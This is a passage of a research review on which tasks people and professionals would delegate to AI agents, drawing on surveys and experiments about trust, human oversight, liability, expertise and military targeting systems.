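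Support for the same condition can also vary widely with what the AI is doing. In another of the newsletter's polls, 59.7% of readers wanted strict human oversight if AI assisted with diagnoses in an emergency room, and only 13.2% rejected AI there altogether. By contrast, few readers considered human oversight enough when AI was managing them.

The percentages deserve little weight. Readers chose whether to take part, and Meyers states that the polls were not designed to represent all of the newsletter's readers, let alone the public. The readership mixes working professionals with consumers interested in technology, and a different group answered each question. The AI boss poll also followed a story about an experimental AI store manager that had helped to fire an employee, which is unlikely to have made readers more favorable to an AI boss.

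### What people ask for in their own words

The fullest evidence on how people would divide a task with an agent comes from Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, recruited through the researchers' own networks and the survey platform Prolific. They wrote 45 short task descriptions, five in each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance, mental health and work. After reading a definition of an AI agent, each person evaluated one randomly chosen task from every area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations.

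The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. This assumes a competent system, which in principle removes one common reason for saying "it depends". Even so, people chose "the entire amount" in only 15.0% of the evaluations, "none" in 16.0%, and something in between in the other 69%.

How much people would delegate varied by area. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) through 2 (a moderate amount) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.96 for work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People would hand over the whole task in 25.3% of communication evaluations and 11.1% of work evaluations. The work tasks included sorting job applicants, monitoring computer systems for threats and preparing expense claims. The average for work therefore combines tasks that could keep someone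 from getting a job with tasks that are mostly tedious. A typical task had fewer than 60 evaluations, too few to separate the two kinds reliably.

These differences fit the idea that willingness to delegate depends on the decision. People also rated how much each task affected their own long-term well-being and that of people they cared about. However, neither rating predicted how much of the task they would hand over after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. High stakes may still reduce delegation by lowering trust, in which case adjusting for trust would hide that effect.

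Trust itself was a strong predictor. Respondents rated their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The averages were 3.02 for the agent, 3.41 for the human and 3.43 for the team. People trusted the team about as much as the human alone, so they evidently did not think adding AI to a competent person made things worse. The 0.41 gap between the agent and the team may reflect the value they place on human involvement. But each respondent rated all three side by side, which encourages comparison, and nobody told them what the human in the team would do. Only experiments that vary the oversight can show whether it changes what people delegate.

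To measure the link between trust and delegation, Wheeler and colleagues fitted a regression to 2,366 of the evaluations, adjusting for the area, the respondent's background and several other ratings. Each additional point of trust in the agent went with 0.473 more points on the delegation scale (95% confidence interval 0.420 to 0.526). Someone who trusted the agent "a lot" would typically want it to do about half a step more of the task than an otherwise similar person who trusted it "a moderate amount". A second model, which treated the answers as ordered categories, gave a similar result, with each point of trust roughly tripling the odds of choosing a higher category.

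This does not prove that raising trust would make people delegate more. They gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, and someone keen to get rid of a task may be more willing to trust whatever could take it over. People who had used AI for the task before also tended to want more automation, as did those who expected to save money. Those who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling tended to want less.

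The amount of collaboration people thought a task needed was almost unrelated to how much of it they would hand over. Someone can want an agent to do most of the work and still expect to be closely involved. The written answers may illustrate this. People who accepted at least a little automation were asked how they would like the AI to do the task. The team classified 2,156 replies, many under more than one heading. About 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and a quarter asked for both. One person, reviewing health routines, wanted the system to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but ask before booking any.

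Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps authority over the decisions that matter. This is a fair description of the replies, but only 8.8% of them included an explicit request for review, approval, a choice, an override or the final say. In many more replies, people described the AI as a helper. This may imply that a person still decides, but they did not say so.

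The true share who want control is probably higher than 8.8%. The question was about how the AI should do the task, not what safeguards it would need, and someone who assumes she can cancel a booking may not think to mention it. People who wanted no automation weren't shown the question, and some of them may have refused automation because they wanted a human in charge.

The questionnaire also included lists of possible reasons. People who wanted AI to do a lot or all of a task could choose reasons in favour, and those who wanted it to do little or none could choose reasons against, including a wish for more human judgement or oversight. Those who chose "a moderate amount", which made up a quarter of all answers, saw neither list. The researchers reasoned that a middle answer did not clearly favour either side, and that offering reasons might force people into a position they had not taken.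 This was a sensible precaution, but it left out the group whose reasons would be most useful for understanding "it depends".

The respondents were not a sample of professionals. About 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, 62% viewed it positively and 29% were aged 18 to 24. Most of the tasks were personal, such as packing lists and budgets, whereas Stanford researchers surveyed workers about tasks in their own occupations. Professionals who answer to an employer or a client might ask for approval steps more often, or for different safeguards.

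### Demand for oversight, demand for regulation

When people name human oversight as their condition, it is reasonable to believe them, even if someone else suggested the wording. The CIPD's commenters raised it unprompted, as did some of Wheeler's respondents. There is also some evidence that people would want oversight even with proof that the AI works. Meyers reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults, in which people considered a medical AI that had proved more accurate than humans at reading scans. Even then, 81% preferred AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. The public may judge its own scans differently from how a radiologist would judge her work, and a combined option is easy to like. Still, if people wanted a human only because they doubted the AI's accuracy, far more than 3% should have chosen the AI alone.

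We can infer much less from an "it depends" given without explanation. The respondent may want oversight, but may also want to delegate a smaller decision, run a longer trial or have time to think.

Most Europeans support using robots and AI to make decisions at work, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Eurobarometer reports that 74% of respondents to the same survey supported rules banning fully automated decisions at work. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must have supported both. Those people presumably accept AI in workplace decisions only if a human remains involved.

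People seldom mention the law when they explain their conditions, so reading a conditional answer as a call for regulation is a weaker inference. Wheeler and colleagues derived eight categories from the written replies, including accuracy, personalisation and human control, but none was about legislation or liability. Their list of reasons for rejecting automation did not include either, so a respondent worried about being sued would have had to write that under "other". The appeal rights in the Daily Tech Insider poll come closest to a legal safeguard, but an employer could grant those without any new law.

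People favour regulation when pollsters ask about it directly. Besides the Europeans who would ban fully automated decisions, 59% of Americans in the Rutgers survey said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks. But people who support a rule may still be unwilling to delegate once it exists. Someone may back a ban on fully automated dismissals because she never wants an AI system to dismiss anyone, and the ban would not make her more willing to let one try. Another person may want the law to require human review everywhere because she doubts that employers would pay for it otherwise. To learn whether a rule would change a professional's answer, a pollster would have to ask what she would delegate today and what she would delegate with that rule in force.

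## Which decisions do professionals want to keep, and why?

In early 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations which tasks in their own jobs they would hand to an AI agent. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports the workers' answers about 844 tasks, a collection called WORKBank. The researchers took the tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, keeping only those that people regularly do on a computer. Another 52 people who research or build AI agents rated how much of each task agents could do at the time.

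Each worker first talked aloud about their job, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. They considered how much they enjoyed each task and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI took over the task. For the main rating, they then scored how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

Shao and colleagues count a task as one workers want automated if its average answer was above 3, a modest threshold since 3 stood for "moderately". By this measure, 46.1% of tasks qualified, but that figure doesn't measure the share of workers who want automation. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less.

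Tax preparers gave the highest possible score to having AI schedule appointments with clients. Compliance officers gave 4.25 to having AI prepare letters that inform people of licensing decisions, which would leave the decision with a person. Near the low end of the scale, accountants gave 1.75 to having AI prepare and examine financial records for accuracy, and editors gave 1.6 to having it write articles.

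The importance of a task doesn't fully explain whether professionals wanted to keep it. Librarians wanted to keep cataloguing books (a rating of 1.67), while computer scientists were happy to hand over approving and adjusting budgets (4.17).

The score for any one task deserves little weight. The team collected 7,016 ratings before dropping occupations with too few respondents, so each task had at most about eight ratings on average. After the team adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation. People in the same occupation evidently disagreed a lot about the same work. The figure was about 40% for 238 tasks with a clearer signal, but the team had chosen those tasks partly because workers agreed about them.

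### How much human involvement a task needs

Workers and AI experts also chose a level for each task on Shao and colleagues' Human Agency Scale. For each level, this table lists occupations where it was the most common rating.

| Level | How the person and the agent divide the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles it alone | Travel agents, according to AI experts |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input | Medical transcriptionists, according to workers |
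| H3 | They are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Lawyers, according to workers |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | Financial examiners, according to workers |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | Editors, according to workers |

A bank's AI agent working at H2 might occasionally ask the loan officer about an unclear payslip. At H4, it could not finish processing a loan application without her assessment of the applicant's business.

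In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose equal partnership with AI. Shao and colleagues describe this as the level workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A lawyer who doubts that AI can draft a contract alone would choose a high level of collaboration even if she would love AI to do it alone. The answers are therefore partly predictions about AI, and in Wheeler and colleagues' survey such answers were a poor guide to how much people would delegate.

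Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. They chose two levels higher for 16.4% of tasks, according to Stanford SALT Lab's project page, *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The gap was especially wide for financial examiners, who check whether banks and other financial firms follow the law. They mostly chose H4, while the experts thought agents could do most of the same tasks alone. Aerospace engineers chose less human involvement than the experts, preferring equal partnership where the experts thought continuous human involvement was necessary.

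Both groups were asked what the task needs, so the gap does not show that workers are trying to keep work AI could do. The experts know more about agents but less than the examiners about what goes wrong in an examination. The experts' ratings on the scale also didn't match closely, with an agreement of 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The experts' ratings are also the most dated part of the study, because they describe the agents of early 2025. Experts today would probably rate many more tasks H1 or H2. It is unknown whether workers' views have changed as much. SALT Lab's page lists no repeat of the survey, though its later projects include JobBench, a May 2026 test of agents on work that professionals want to delegate. Newer evidence comes from surveys of single professions, which mostly cover use and worries, and from an observational study that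 applied the Human Agency Scale to what people actually did.

### What the third most common fear was

Shao and colleagues used a language model to sort the worries workers raised when describing how they imagined using AI. About 28% of the workers expressed a fear or other negative feeling. Of these, 45.0% distrusted AI's accuracy or abilities, 23.0% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% mentioned the absence of human qualities.

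Stanford HAI's summary, *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the third fear as "the lack of human oversight" and presents all three percentages as shares of the workers surveyed. SALT Lab's page calls this fear the absence of "human touch", which is closer to the paper. The paper's category covers losing the human touch, losing creative control and wanting to keep agency in decisions. Wanting to keep agency is related to oversight, but someone who wants to make a decision herself would not be satisfied with supervising an agent that makes it.

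About 13%, 6% and 5% of everyone surveyed expressed the three fears, respectively. These shares are low partly because nobody asked the workers directly what they feared, and more would probably have agreed with each worry if it had been on a list. Still, the study doesn't show that 16% of workers worry about a lack of oversight.

### What four professions hand over and keep

Physicians use AI mostly for reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those asked about their practice, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The association's summary puts AI use at over 80%, but that includes 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. 72% reported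 using AI for at least one purpose.

The association did not ask physicians which decisions they would refuse to give up. The low figure for diagnosis suggests that they keep that decision for themselves, though some may have no suitable tool. Nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret pathology or radiology results, which is consistent with this. But 70% thought AI could improve their wellbeing by taking over some clinical tasks. When asked what would help them adopt AI tools, 88% considered it important that a trusted body validates a tool's safety and effectiveness and keeps monitoring it, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy.

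Most lawyers want to keep advice and advocacy for themselves. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax, risk management and government. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to several of these professions. Of the legal professionals who used generative AI, 80% used it for research and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. In a 2024 survey by the institute, only 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice. Across the professions surveyed that year, over 95% thought it ethical to trust AI with basic administration, but fewer than 10% would be comfortable letting it represent clients in court or make final decisions on complex matters.

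These limits do not mean that professionals reject agents. Warren reports in *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal* that 47% of the legal respondents in the 2026 survey thought agents should be used for legal work, while 22% thought they should not. The most common reason for hesitation was a general fear of the unknown, followed by the need for careful monitoring. One US lawyer was comfortable prompting an AI system and reviewing the result, but thought an agent acting on their behalf "removes oversight a step too far".

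Heads of legal departments seem to set similar conditions. *Human oversight remains key in legal profession's adoption of artificial intelligence* (So, 2026) reports a survey by Paragon Legal, a San Francisco firm, in which 53% of legal leaders would trust AI only under human supervision. Just 37% would trust it even to influence significant legal decisions. In another survey, covered by The Akron Legal News, 96% of respondents from legal teams said they would use AI more extensively if accountability for errors were clearer. However, 94% already relied on AI for contract work, and their answer did not commit them to any specific increase.

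Accountants seem more willing than lawyers to accept advice from AI. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2024 survey, 65% of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with AI recommending tax planning strategies, almost four times the share of lawyers who accepted AI giving legal advice. The wording may explain part of that gap. A recommendation can go to the accountant, who then decides what to tell the client, whereas "giving legal advice" suggests that the AI advises the client directly.

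Accountants want to keep responsibility for whether the numbers are right. This fits the low score for examining records in WORKBank and the worries their professional bodies report. ICAS (2026), the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, found that 72% of accounting professionals feared generative AI could make errors or reach incorrect decisions. ACCA, an international accountancy body, reports in *AI driving increased use of real-time data by accountants* (2026) that most finance teams had concerns about the integrity of AI-generated analysis. Neither figure shows what would change their minds. ACCA recommends keeping human intervention "at critical junctures", according to Scottish Financial News' *AI is reshaping accountants' work as automation offers greater opportunities and responsibilities*, but its members may not require this before delegating work to AI.

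There is much less evidence on human resources staff. Comments from some of them on the CIPD poll suggest they would keep decisions about hiring and dismissal. Employees would agree, at least about layoffs. There is little evidence on which tasks HR staff already delegate to AI, or what would persuade them to delegate more.

### Would more accurate AI be enough?

Doubt about accuracy is the reason professionals give most often. It was the largest group of fears in WORKBank and the top reason for keeping generative AI out of one's work in the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey. But some workers evidently have other reasons, which better AI would not remove. WORKBank's main question asked workers to imagine an AI that could do the task well, and more than half of the tasks still did not average above 3, though some workers may not have believed the premise.

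How much workers wanted a task automated was also only weakly correlated with how well the experts thought AI could do it (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). Either accuracy matters less than people say, or workers don't know which tasks AI does well. Past failures may also still affect their views. In Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers*, a corporate lawyer said that reports of AI inventing court cases had left people feeling they couldn't trust anything it produced, even as such errors became less of an issue.

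Professionals use AI even when they worry about its errors. *AI now 'firmly mainstream' and used by 94% of lawyers*, from Today's Wills and Probate, reports a survey of 543 legal professionals by LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools. While 94% used AI for legal work, 83% worried about lawyers relying on inaccurate or fabricated information. Concern about accuracy seems to affect how much checking lawyers think they should do more than whether they use AI.

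When professionals want to keep a decision because they know the individual case, their argument is also partly about accuracy. A loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell last spring only because one customer paid late. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey, the president of a US tax firm similarly asked whether AI would know that a firm does something a certain way for a reason. If the officer can write down what she knows, the agent can use it, and her argument becomes much weaker. It is stronger when the applicant would mention the relevant fact only in conversation with someone who thought to ask. In WORKBank, the tasks that workers placed at H5 stood out more for interpersonal communication than for uncertainty or high stakes.

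### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Some professionals keep a decision because they expect to be blamed for it anyway. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that might increase their trust in AI and their use of it, 31% put clear liability rules first, about twice the share expected if they had ranked the options at random. That option also had the best average rank. But all seven options were regulatory, so the ranking can't show whether physicians care more about liability than accuracy. A better test would be to ask whether they would delegate a decision if the hospital accepted full liability for it.

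The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) why this worry can be reasonable. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

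One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because the indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving power. Many early accounts blamed the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and returned control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. The pilots made mistakes, but the designers had left them to handle the hardest moments of the flight with few chances to prepare.

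The loan officer who signs decisions she had no time to read is in a similar position, because the bank can use her signature to blame her if a loan goes bad. It is sensible for her to keep the whole decision, since she then at least controls what she will answer for. But she has just as much reason to refuse to oversee the agent. A bank that adds a human signature to reassure its customers may therefore make the agent less acceptable to the employee who has to sign.

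Fear of blame can also push professionals towards AI. If a physician overrules an AI tool that turns out to be right, the decision may be harder to defend than if they had followed it. Liability is therefore a poor guide to which decisions professionals ought to keep, although it may explain much of what they do.

### Duty to a client or patient

In the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 59% of attorneys who chose not to use AI cited ethical concerns, the most common reason. Such concerns can involve several different duties. The D.C. Bar's summary of an American Bar Association opinion on AI lists competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and fees. A more secure system might satisfy a lawyer who worries about confidentiality, while enough time to check the work might satisfy one who worries about supervision.

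Others may believe that clients and patients are owed a person's judgement. That would explain why so few professionals would let AI make final decisions on complex matters, but surveys rarely separate this view from doubts about quality, so it is hard to know how many hold it. Ethical duties don't rule out all use of AI by lawyers. Use among Texas attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, with no comparable change in their duties to clients.

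### Losing skills, and enjoying the work

Professionals worry about AI eroding skills, but more for others than for themselves. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of physicians were very or somewhat concerned that AI would erode the skills of medical students and residents, while 28% were as concerned about their own. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% were worried about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than thirty. Physicians who learned the job without AI may well be right that their own skills are less at risk.

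Surveys in other professions offer some support for this. Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in 2026, and Legaltech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report warns of widening gap* (2026) describes a generation that may take longer to develop independent judgement. But Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) concludes from a survey of more than 700 lawyers that AI is not eroding skills. Neither survey tested anyone's skills, and people may not notice a gradual decline in their own.

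Even if the risk is real, professionals can get the practice they need without keeping every decision. A bank could have its junior officers decide one file in five before they see the agent's answer, and would not need its most experienced officer to decide every file.

Other people want to do the work themselves. In WORKBank, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of -0.28) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (-0.22). Both correlations are weak, but the one with enjoyment is at least as strong. In arts, design and media, workers wanted automation for only 17.1% of tasks. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but with "no content creation."

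It can be hard to tell whether professionals want to keep a decision out of pride or to protect their income. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law said that an agent able to mimic 80% to 90% of lawyers' process would undercut the advice they give. The lawyer may have meant the value of legal judgement, fees, or both.

A designer who likes drawing may turn down an agent that she believes would draw just as well. Since she already thinks the agent is capable, evidence of its accuracy won't change her mind, and it is not obvious that it should. Enjoyment is a much weaker reason for keeping a decision about someone else, such as whether to approve a loan, because an applicant who is wrongly refused gains nothing from the loan officer's enjoyment of making the decision.

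### Do experts delegate more than novices?

WORKBank suggests that more experienced workers are slightly more willing to delegate. Workers with over ten years' experience rated their desire for automation 0.23 points higher on the five-point scale than otherwise similar workers with one or two years. Experience might increase willingness to delegate because experts can spot an agent's mistakes, or reduce it because they have more to contribute. The ratings measure what workers said they wanted, not what they delegated in practice.

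In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed twenty data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company. Each spent 30 minutes working with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task the company had used to hire data scientists. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their self-reported data science skills rather than their job titles.

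The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a stand-in. Left to itself, the agent would typically build the stand-in from certain columns and then predict it from those same columns. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, then find that long hours predict leaving. The resulting model appears to be at least 90% accurate but does not show who will actually leave.

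Ten of the twelve novices left building the model to the agent, compared with three of the eight experts. Most of the other experts steered the method themselves. Experts tended to report more trust in delegating to AI (a correlation of 0.51), and seven of the eight were in the study's higher-trust group, so distrust was not why they delegated less. Some novices delegated without much trust because they saw no alternative. One designer felt uncomfortable asking AI to do something she did not know how to do, "But I need to."

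The experts' involvement meant they finished less. Only two of the eight experts ended with a working model and example results, compared with half of the novices. But the experts understood their work better, averaging 51% on questions about what they had built, while novices averaged 22%. Across all participants, people who led more of the work tended to understand it better (a correlation of 0.73) but complete less of it (-0.59). The time limit probably made this trade-off sharper than it would be in a normal working week.

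Expertise did not reliably prevent the circular flaw. Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had the flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, and four of them were experts. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists. Three experts scored zero on understanding after leaving most of the work to the agent. One of them handed everything to several agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

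These findings can be reconciled with WORKBank's. Its workers rated tasks they already knew, and experienced people may be glad to hand off work they have done many times. Ma and colleagues gave everyone an unfamiliar dataset. One expert said he reads only the agent's summaries in his daily work but starts more manually when the data are new to him. How much experts delegate may therefore depend less on their expertise than on whether the case looks routine. Ma and colleagues' study had only 20 participants, all from one company, so it can suggest this but not establish it.

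It also gives a reason to be careful with what people say about keeping control. Before the session, participants used the Human Agency Scale to rate how involved they usually are when working with AI. Two researchers then rated how involved each person had actually been. Seven of the twelve novices had been less involved than they said and none had been more involved, so the novices' average fell by more than a full level. Experts' self-ratings were about right on average. The novices may have been less involved partly because the task was unfamiliar, since they had rated their usual work. But hardly anyone revised their answer afterwards. One designer described his work as human-led, then pasted the whole assignment into the agent and sent one more message, asking whether the result met all the requirements.

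## Does human oversight make people more willing to delegate?

In most experiments on this question, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they kept some control over the result. Experiments are useful here because people can misjudge their own habits, as novices did in Ma and colleagues' study when they overestimated their involvement. A researcher can give control to one group but not another, and compare their choices.

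### Being allowed to change the answer

The idea comes largely from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In its first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real American high school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

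When choosing the model meant accepting all its forecasts unchanged, 32% of participants chose it. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule half of the forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, tested how little control people needed to choose the model. When they could not adjust its forecasts, 47% chose it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Two percentiles is small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5, so people apparently wanted some control but cared little how much. On average, those allowed to move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5, and those allowed 2 moved it by only 1.3.

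Some increase was to be expected, because people can leave an adjustable model as it is and use it like a fixed one. But the increase was surprisingly large given how little control people gained.

Control also made people more willing to accept forecasts from another person. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others those of an earlier participant. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share using the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share using the other person's from 21% to 41%. People's reluctance to use forecasts they can't adjust may therefore reflect a general dislike of being bound by mistakes that aren't their own, whether a person or a machine makes them.

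A later experiment with the same task found a much smaller effect. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, told 292 people in Switzerland that a model's estimates and another person's were equally accurate on average, then had them choose between the two. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

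The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model's estimates and their own. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the choice was between the model and another person, and participants who could adjust the model's estimates could also adjust the person's. The 7 points therefore measure only how much more the ability to adjust increased the model's appeal than the person's. If it made someone equally more willing to accept either source, the result would not change. Participants who could adjust also knew that they had a 40% chance of receiving the source they had not picked, which made their choice matter less.

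Both experiments differ greatly from a loan officer's work. Few participants were professional forecasters, only a few dollars were at stake, and wrong forecasts did not harm any students.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Real AI systems combine many features, so people who dislike an unsupervised system may be objecting to its purpose rather than the lack of supervision. A conjoint experiment estimates the effect of each feature separately by asking respondents to judge profiles whose features the researcher varies at random. These two invented profiles of a military AI system differ in four ways.

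| Feature | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence | Strikes |
| Precision | Moderate | Maximum |
| Control | Shared by human and machine | Fully autonomous |
| Regulatory oversight | International | None |

Suppose an officer rates their trust in A at 4 out of 5 and in B at 2. B is more precise, so greater precision can't explain the officer's higher trust in A. Any of the other three features could, and we can't tell which from one comparison.

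With several hundred ratings, the researcher can compare the average rating of profiles that had international oversight with the average rating of those that had none. Because the other features were assigned at random, both groups contain roughly equal shares of strikes, autonomous systems and precise systems. The effects of those features cancel out, so the difference between the two averages is the average effect of oversight, known as the average marginal component effect.

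### What raised trust among senior officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The American military draws its generals and admirals from these colleges' students. In October 2023, each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an opponent of similar strength. The scenarios varied the four features in the example and five others: the platform (ground, air or space), the number of civilian deaths, the number of soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, and which other country had adopted the technology.

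Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. These are the main effects.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Control shared by human and machine | -0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence | Strikes | +0.07 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International oversight | No regulation | +0.09 |
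| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0 to 2 civilian deaths | -0.31 |

Shared control and international oversight each made a difference of a little over a third of a step, about as much as precision and far less than civilian deaths. It is striking that they mattered at all, because the scenarios already stated how precise the system was and how many people it killed. Officers who cared only about results had no reason to consider who supervised it. Some may have reasoned that good results in one war do not guarantee good results in the next.

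Officers trusted systems with shared control more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Average trust was 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. Officers may have trusted manually operated systems less because they saw little point in an AI system that a person has to operate throughout. Autonomy mattered most when lives were at stake, with trust dropping by 0.12 for fully autonomous systems used in strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

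International oversight raised trust compared with no regulation, but American oversight did almost exactly as well. The averages were 0.67 and 0.66, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The officers evidently wanted somebody to regulate the technology. Some argued for an international body in their comments, but the experiment gives little reason to think it had to be one. Lushenko also found signs that officers who supported congressional approval for military AI trusted it more. That result is weaker because Lushenko could not assign this opinion at random.

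*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) used a small convenience sample of senior officers who were within reach. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, which produced over 800 ratings. When nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities took the same survey a month later, they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially ones that helped most with the mission.

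The article presents the results as evidence about AI that advises leaders on strategy, but the officers read about a technology that troops use in the field. In 2024, Lushenko described the same survey as being about partnering with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably draw on similar considerations at every level of war. That may be true, but officers might demand less supervision of an adviser than of a weapon, because advice on whether to escalate a crisis leads to deaths only if a leader acts on it.

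AI has also changed a great deal since October 2023. The officers answered the survey less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and few had probably worked with an AI agent. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) cites press reports that AI now plays a central role in selecting targets for American and Israeli operations against Iran. Officers who have since seen such systems succeed or fail could trust them more or less than the survey suggests.

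The comparisons between features are probably more reliable today than the levels of trust, because the scenarios told officers how well the system worked rather than asking them to judge the AI of 2023. The result for shared control is the least certain to apply to AI agents. An officer who shares control of a drone can approve each target, but nobody can approve every step an agent takes, so shared control now guarantees less human oversight than it did.

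### When the person already has the final say

In the most realistic of the military experiments, every participant was already the human in the loop. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested how it affected decisions to strike. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

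Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The researchers were testing a common fear among legal scholars that soldiers would approve whatever the AI recommended. They found no sign of that and strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

Explanations reduced participants' aversion to the AI. Shereshevsky reports that the gap between the human source and the AI disappeared when participants received more detailed information about a recommendation, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

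This result conflicts less than it seems to with the forecasting experiments, where a token amount of control was enough. Participants here held back even though they could reject any strike, but all of them had this veto, so the experiment couldn't show how people would have responded without it. The veto may have made the AI more acceptable, though still less acceptable than a human officer. A veto is also hard to use well without information. Someone who sees only a name and a recommendation can't tell whether to agree or refuse. Neither can a loan officer who sees that the agent refused a loan but can't see the payslips behind the decision.

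Soldiers may behave differently in real operations than in a study. The paper cites reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed to this passage and wondered whether the study's participants had been more careful because researchers were watching. Time pressure is another possible explanation, and so is habit, since an operator who has approved hundreds of targets may no longer look at each one as a survey respondent would.

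Making people more willing to accept a recommendation is an improvement only if the recommendation is good. An explanation can help people notice that the AI is wrong, but it can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

### Agents that act before asking

Forecasting models and targeting systems give advice, whereas an agent can act before anyone has seen its plan. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech using OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent after each task.

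Students worried most about having the agent write and send an email to a professor. Their trust averaged 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. The researchers considered it riskier to have the agent find the right version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing. That task worried students less, probably because the agent only reported what it found and students could check it themselves.

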